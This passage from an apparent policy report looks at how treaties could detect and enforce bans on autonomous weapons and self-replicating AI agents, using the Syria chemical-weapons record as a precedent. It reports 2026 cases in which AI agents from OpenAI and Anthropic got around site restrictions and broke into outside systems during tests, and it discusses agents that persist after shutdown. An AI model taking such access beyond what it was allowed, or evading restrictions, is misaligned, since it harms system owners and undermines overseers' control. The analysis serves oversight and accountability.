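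Even the organisation that started an agent may not know that copies remain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that their operator believes it has shut down. The evidence would also be scattered. The cloud provider sees an odd account, the victim sees an intrusion and the developer might recognise the model, but none of them has to tell the others. Public databases of AI incidents accept reports from people who notice something wrong, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that no government or company has committed to investigating those reports. A treaty could fix that at fairly low expense by naming an office in each country that must receive such reports and pass them on.

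Whistleblowers are most useful when an organisation is hiding something. If a laboratory conceals a model's escape, or an intelligence agency builds a self-spreading agent, several employees will probably know. Scher suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer informants and their families asylum. Neither reward helps if nobody notices that a model has escaped, or if someone working alone releases an agent.

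Intelligence agencies might be the first to see a self-replicating AI spreading across borders, since they already watch foreign networks. But they might not tell a treaty body, because reporting a copy on a foreign server would reveal that they could see into that server.

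## Enforcing the bans against states, companies and armed groups

No world police force exists, so after a breach of either ban was found, another government would have to show who broke the ban, connect that person to a state and choose a lawful response. Governments have tried all of this with chemical weapons, and the fullest record is from Syria. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 provide a test of the same steps against companies.

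### Connecting the act to a state

The International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. It answers for its soldiers, police and spies even if they exceed their orders. It answers for private people and companies mainly when it directed or controlled what they did.

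If an army's soldiers launch a drone that attacks villagers, the army therefore can't blame the software. Responsibility is less clear if the army gives the drone to a militia. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels, but did not find that it had controlled the operations in which they committed abuses. The court therefore held the United States responsible for its support but not for the abuses. A government that arms a militia with autonomous drones could use the same defence unless a treaty forbids the transfer itself, as the paragraph deleted from the Geneva draft might have done.

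If a private company's AI model escapes, the company's home state is responsible only if it broke a duty of its own, such as the proposed duty to prevent replication. Any state that is responsible must stop the breach and repair the harm, usually by paying compensation.

### Who may complain, and how they may respond

The articles distinguish injured states from others with a legal interest. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Tams, 2002) calls this a "differentiated regime of injury". A country is clearly injured if a banned drone kills its citizens. Every party to a treaty counts as injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them. Much the same test determines whether one party can suspend a treaty alone. Other states may complain if the obligation protects a common interest. They can demand that the violator stop and compensate the victims, but cannot claim money for themselves.

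Gambia relied on this principle in 2019, when it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a minority with no particular connection to Gambia. It could bring the case only because both countries had accepted the clause in the Genocide Convention that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. If a ban lacked a similar clause, states would have the right to complain about violations, but often no court could hear the case.

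An injured state may also take countermeasures, acts that would normally break its obligations towards the violator, such as ceasing to honour an aviation agreement. It must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate and end when the violator complies. They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a humanitarian rule against reprisals, so a state could not respond to an autonomous attack on villagers by attacking the violator's villagers.

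The Commission left open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures. This matters because a small country that suffers an attack may have little economic power over the attacker. Its allies can still take many unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as cutting aid, expelling diplomats or refusing to sell weapons.

Export controls work best on parts that few companies make, so they suit advanced chips better than drones. Iran built a large drone programme under decades of sanctions, partly by buying civilian components. Even chip controls would do little to stop a self-replicating agent that runs on other people's chips.

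### Serious breaches of peremptory norms

Stronger duties apply if a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm. Article 40 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines a serious breach as a "gross or systematic failure" to fulfil the obligation. Under article 41, all other states must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it.

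In its commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation*, the Commission acknowledges that the duty to cooperate may go beyond existing law. The duty of non-recognition is better established, but it is much easier to apply to seized territory than to weapons. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void and no country recognised it. A drone attack usually leaves nothing comparable for other governments to refuse to recognise.

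The duty not to assist would be more useful, because a country that kept supplying parts for autonomous drones that an army systematically sent against civilians could be in breach too. The injured country also couldn't waive the wider community's interest by accepting the situation under pressure. But neither proposed ban is peremptory, so both rules would apply only when a breach also violated a peremptory norm, such as the basic rules of humanitarian law, and a single malfunction probably wouldn't qualify.

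Peremptory status also doesn't guarantee victims a hearing. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that a state's immunity in foreign courts is procedural, so the state keeps it even if it has breached a peremptory norm. A family would therefore usually be unable to sue another country's army in its own country's courts.

### What worked in Syria, and what did not

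Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan, which the Security Council endorsed. Foreign ships then removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction. This removal was the most successful part of the effort to disarm Syria, and it required both a military threat and Russia's cooperation.

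Syria kept some weapons and continued to use them. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body, to identify the attackers. Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* describes how Russia supported the team but later rejected its findings, which placed some of the blame on Russia's Syrian allies. On 16 November 2017 Russia vetoed an American proposal to renew the team's mandate, with eleven members in favour and two against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The United Nations recorded that a 30-day extension failed the next day despite 12 votes in favour. The team had to stop work.

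In June 2018 the convention's members then voted to move the job of identifying attackers to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. Its investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah. In April 2021, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. According to Newsday, no member had been punished this way before.

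The suspension came eight years after Syria joined and did not disarm it. Syria's new envoy to the OPCW says the Assad government used chemical weapons for 12 years and that the last documented case was on 5 December 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. That was three days before Assad fell. If the envoy is right, Western air strikes in 2017 and 2018, which the Security Council had not authorised, did not end the use either. Losing its vote at the OPCW mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

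Assad had declared 26 chemical weapons sites in Syria, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* mentions more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026, after the government had changed, inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

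The suspension did help at this stage, because the new government wanted Syria's rights back and so had a reason to cooperate. DW reported that the OPCW restored them by consensus in July 2026, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision. The investigations may also be useful in court. Syria told the Security Council in September that it was preparing its first hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

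A CCW protocol would have no such organisation unless states created one. They would also have to let it decide by vote, because under consensus Syria could have blocked its own suspension.

### When the violator is a great power

Russia is a harder case than Syria because it can veto Security Council action against itself. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* said in October 2025 that Ukraine had reported over 10,000 Russian breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2022. It added that three OPCW reports had confirmed violations along the front, and it asked the organisation to identify who was responsible. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) said that the organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves.

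Members have at least kept Russia off the OPCW's 41-member governing council. Russia lost its seat by a single vote in 2023 and has tried and failed to regain it every year since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia's repeated attempts suggest that it values the seat, but there is no sign that losing it has changed what Russian soldiers do in Ukraine.

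Sanctions can reach the individuals involved. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reported in 2025 that the European Union had frozen the assets of 25 people and six companies over the use and spread of chemical weapons, with the measures set to run until October 2026. The list covers more than one country's programme. Such sanctions hurt a scientist who wants to travel or a supplier that needs foreign banks, but they may have little effect on a general who does neither.

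Treaty drafters could improve on this record by letting investigators open a case without a government's request. They could also agree in advance on the consequences of certain findings, so that members would not have to decide each time whether to antagonize Russia or the United States. A great power might refuse to join a treaty with these terms, or leave it before a case concluded, but the evidence would still be useful. In 2016, with the Security Council deadlocked, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials.

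These measures would make breaking a ban less attractive, but they would not force a great power to stop. Military help for the victim may do more. If Russia used banned autonomous drones, giving Ukraine jammers and air defences would probably reduce the harm faster than a court case.

### Proving intent when a machine chose the target

The International Criminal Court tries people, not states or machines. Its prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and it is generally not enough that the accused knew it might follow.

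Suppose a captain sends an autonomous drone to search a village for fighters, knowing that it sometimes mistakes farm tools for rifles, and it kills four farmers. If the drone makes this mistake on almost every flight, he knew it would kill civilians. If it does so on one flight in 50, he took a serious risk, but a court would probably not convict him of intentionally attacking civilians. His general might also escape conviction. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about, but only crimes by the people under them, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

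Drafters could avoid much of this difficulty by making it a crime to knowingly use a weapon that selects people as targets, whatever happens afterwards. A prosecutor would have to prove that the captain knew what kind of weapon he was launching, which his training and orders would usually show. The captain could still argue that he had chosen a "specific group of targets" himself, so the offence would need a tighter definition than the one in the Geneva elements.

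The court's members could add this crime to its statute, as they did for blinding lasers in 2017, although such amendments do not bind members that reject them. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court. The Security Council can refer crimes in non-member countries to it, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in May 2014 that the other 13 council members supported.

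National courts would therefore have to do most of the enforcing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make violations a crime at home and to apply that law to its citizens abroad. Both bans should include the same requirement. The CCW's amended mines protocol is weaker. It requires criminal penalties for people who *wilfully* kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. That wording would revive the problem of intent if it were applied to autonomous weapons.

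The immunity of serving leaders is another obstacle for foreign courts. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled an arrest warrant for Assad because he was still president when judges issued it, though the court allowed for a new one. An army officer would usually have less protection than a president, but he could be arrested only if he travelled to a country willing to do it.

### Companies and the AI incidents of 2026

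In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, and it got around the site's restrictions without being told to. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but not patient records.

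ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers related incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and then found a fourth case. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, the fourth case dated from January but went undetected until August, even though Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test sessions.

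None of these press accounts reports that an agent copied itself onto an outside machine. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but that isn't evidence of replication, because a company can run hundreds of agents from one model on its own servers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Australia that it had found no evidence of "ongoing access". The incidents therefore test how governments and companies respond to an agent that accesses systems it shouldn't, but they don't show that the feared kind of escape has happened.

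Detection was slow in the Medicare case. Documents later tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, give this sequence:

- The agent entered the site on 18 June, which was early on 19 June in Australia.
- OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
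- Staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September validating and investigating the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay far too long but also ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

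Identifying the agent's developer was easy because OpenAI admitted the agent was its own. Blaming a state would have been much harder, because OpenAI is not part of the US government and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the government directed the test. Australia could at most have argued that the United States failed to regulate the company properly. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

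The problem with the captain's drone also arises in criminal law. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed that the AI agent's behaviour was unintended. A taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law suits AI agents.

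The table estimates what several duties would have changed, and what they might do about a model that had copied itself.

| Duty on the company | In the Medicare case | If a copy had escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | Notice by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner | Other countries could start searching sooner, but only once the company knew |
| Review each agent's activity within a week | Possible discovery in June, about seven weeks sooner | Much better than two months, though copies can spread in hours |
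| Stop an agent when it tries to get around a refusal | Might have prevented the access | Might prevent the first copy |
| Shut down the agent and trace its copies | Little, with no sign of continuing access | Essential, but the company would need help from the machines' owners |
| Pay for harm without proof of intent | A modest bill for the investigation and repairs | Possibly more than the company could pay |

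A reporting deadline is the easiest duty to enforce, but by itself it would not have shortened the longest delay, the 55 days before OpenAI knew. It might also encourage companies to monitor their agents less closely. Governments should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents, and should punish late reporting more heavily than an honest accident. Automated reviews will still miss things, as Anthropic's did. Governments also need an office that reads the reports, because a deadline would not have helped with an email that nobody opened for a day and a half.

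A California law already requires developers of advanced AI to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so it would exclude the Medicare breach. Reports go to a California agency, so a foreign victim might not be told. OpenAI told ITPro that the field lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it later introduced its own framework.

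Space law offers a good precedent for liability without fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless, and this covers private launches from its territory. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule would give governments a financial reason to supervise AI companies and spare victims from having to prove what engineers knew.

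The comparison is less helpful for models that anyone can download, because people in many countries may have modified and run the same file. The person or company that starts an agent should normally be liable for it. If that person is a criminal with no money, victims would need insurance or a common compensation fund.

Companies are in one respect easier to punish than great powers, because a government can fine a company that sells in its market or ban its products until the company accepts monitoring and reporting duties. Australia cannot do much to the United States, for example, but it has some leverage over OpenAI, which wants Australian customers. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027, which could include such duties before any treaty exists.

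### Armed groups with cheap drones

Armed groups cannot join either treaty, though humanitarian law already binds those that are parties to a conflict. They may care little about sanctions or diplomatic isolation, but some want recognition. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines, and it could offer a similar pledge on autonomous weapons. Such a pledge will work best with groups that hope to govern and need outside support.

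States would have to deal with the rest through their own laws. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a useful model. It requires every country to have criminal laws and export controls to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The great powers supported it, perhaps because it targeted terrorists and did not restrict their own arsenals. They might accept a similar resolution on autonomous weapons or self-spreading agents for the same reason.

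A ban would be much harder to enforce for drones than for nerve agents, because controls on small drones and image-recognition software would burden farmers and photographers more than militants. Police and customs officers would do better to concentrate on explosives, detonators and military-grade munitions, which have fewer innocent buyers. Investigators could also trace parts from crashed drones, and prosecutors could charge suppliers who knew where their goods were going.

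An armed group that released a self-spreading agent would leave no explosives to trace, so the most useful obligations would fall on the countries whose servers the copies reached. Those countries would have to shut the copies down, preserve the evidence and tell other affected countries.
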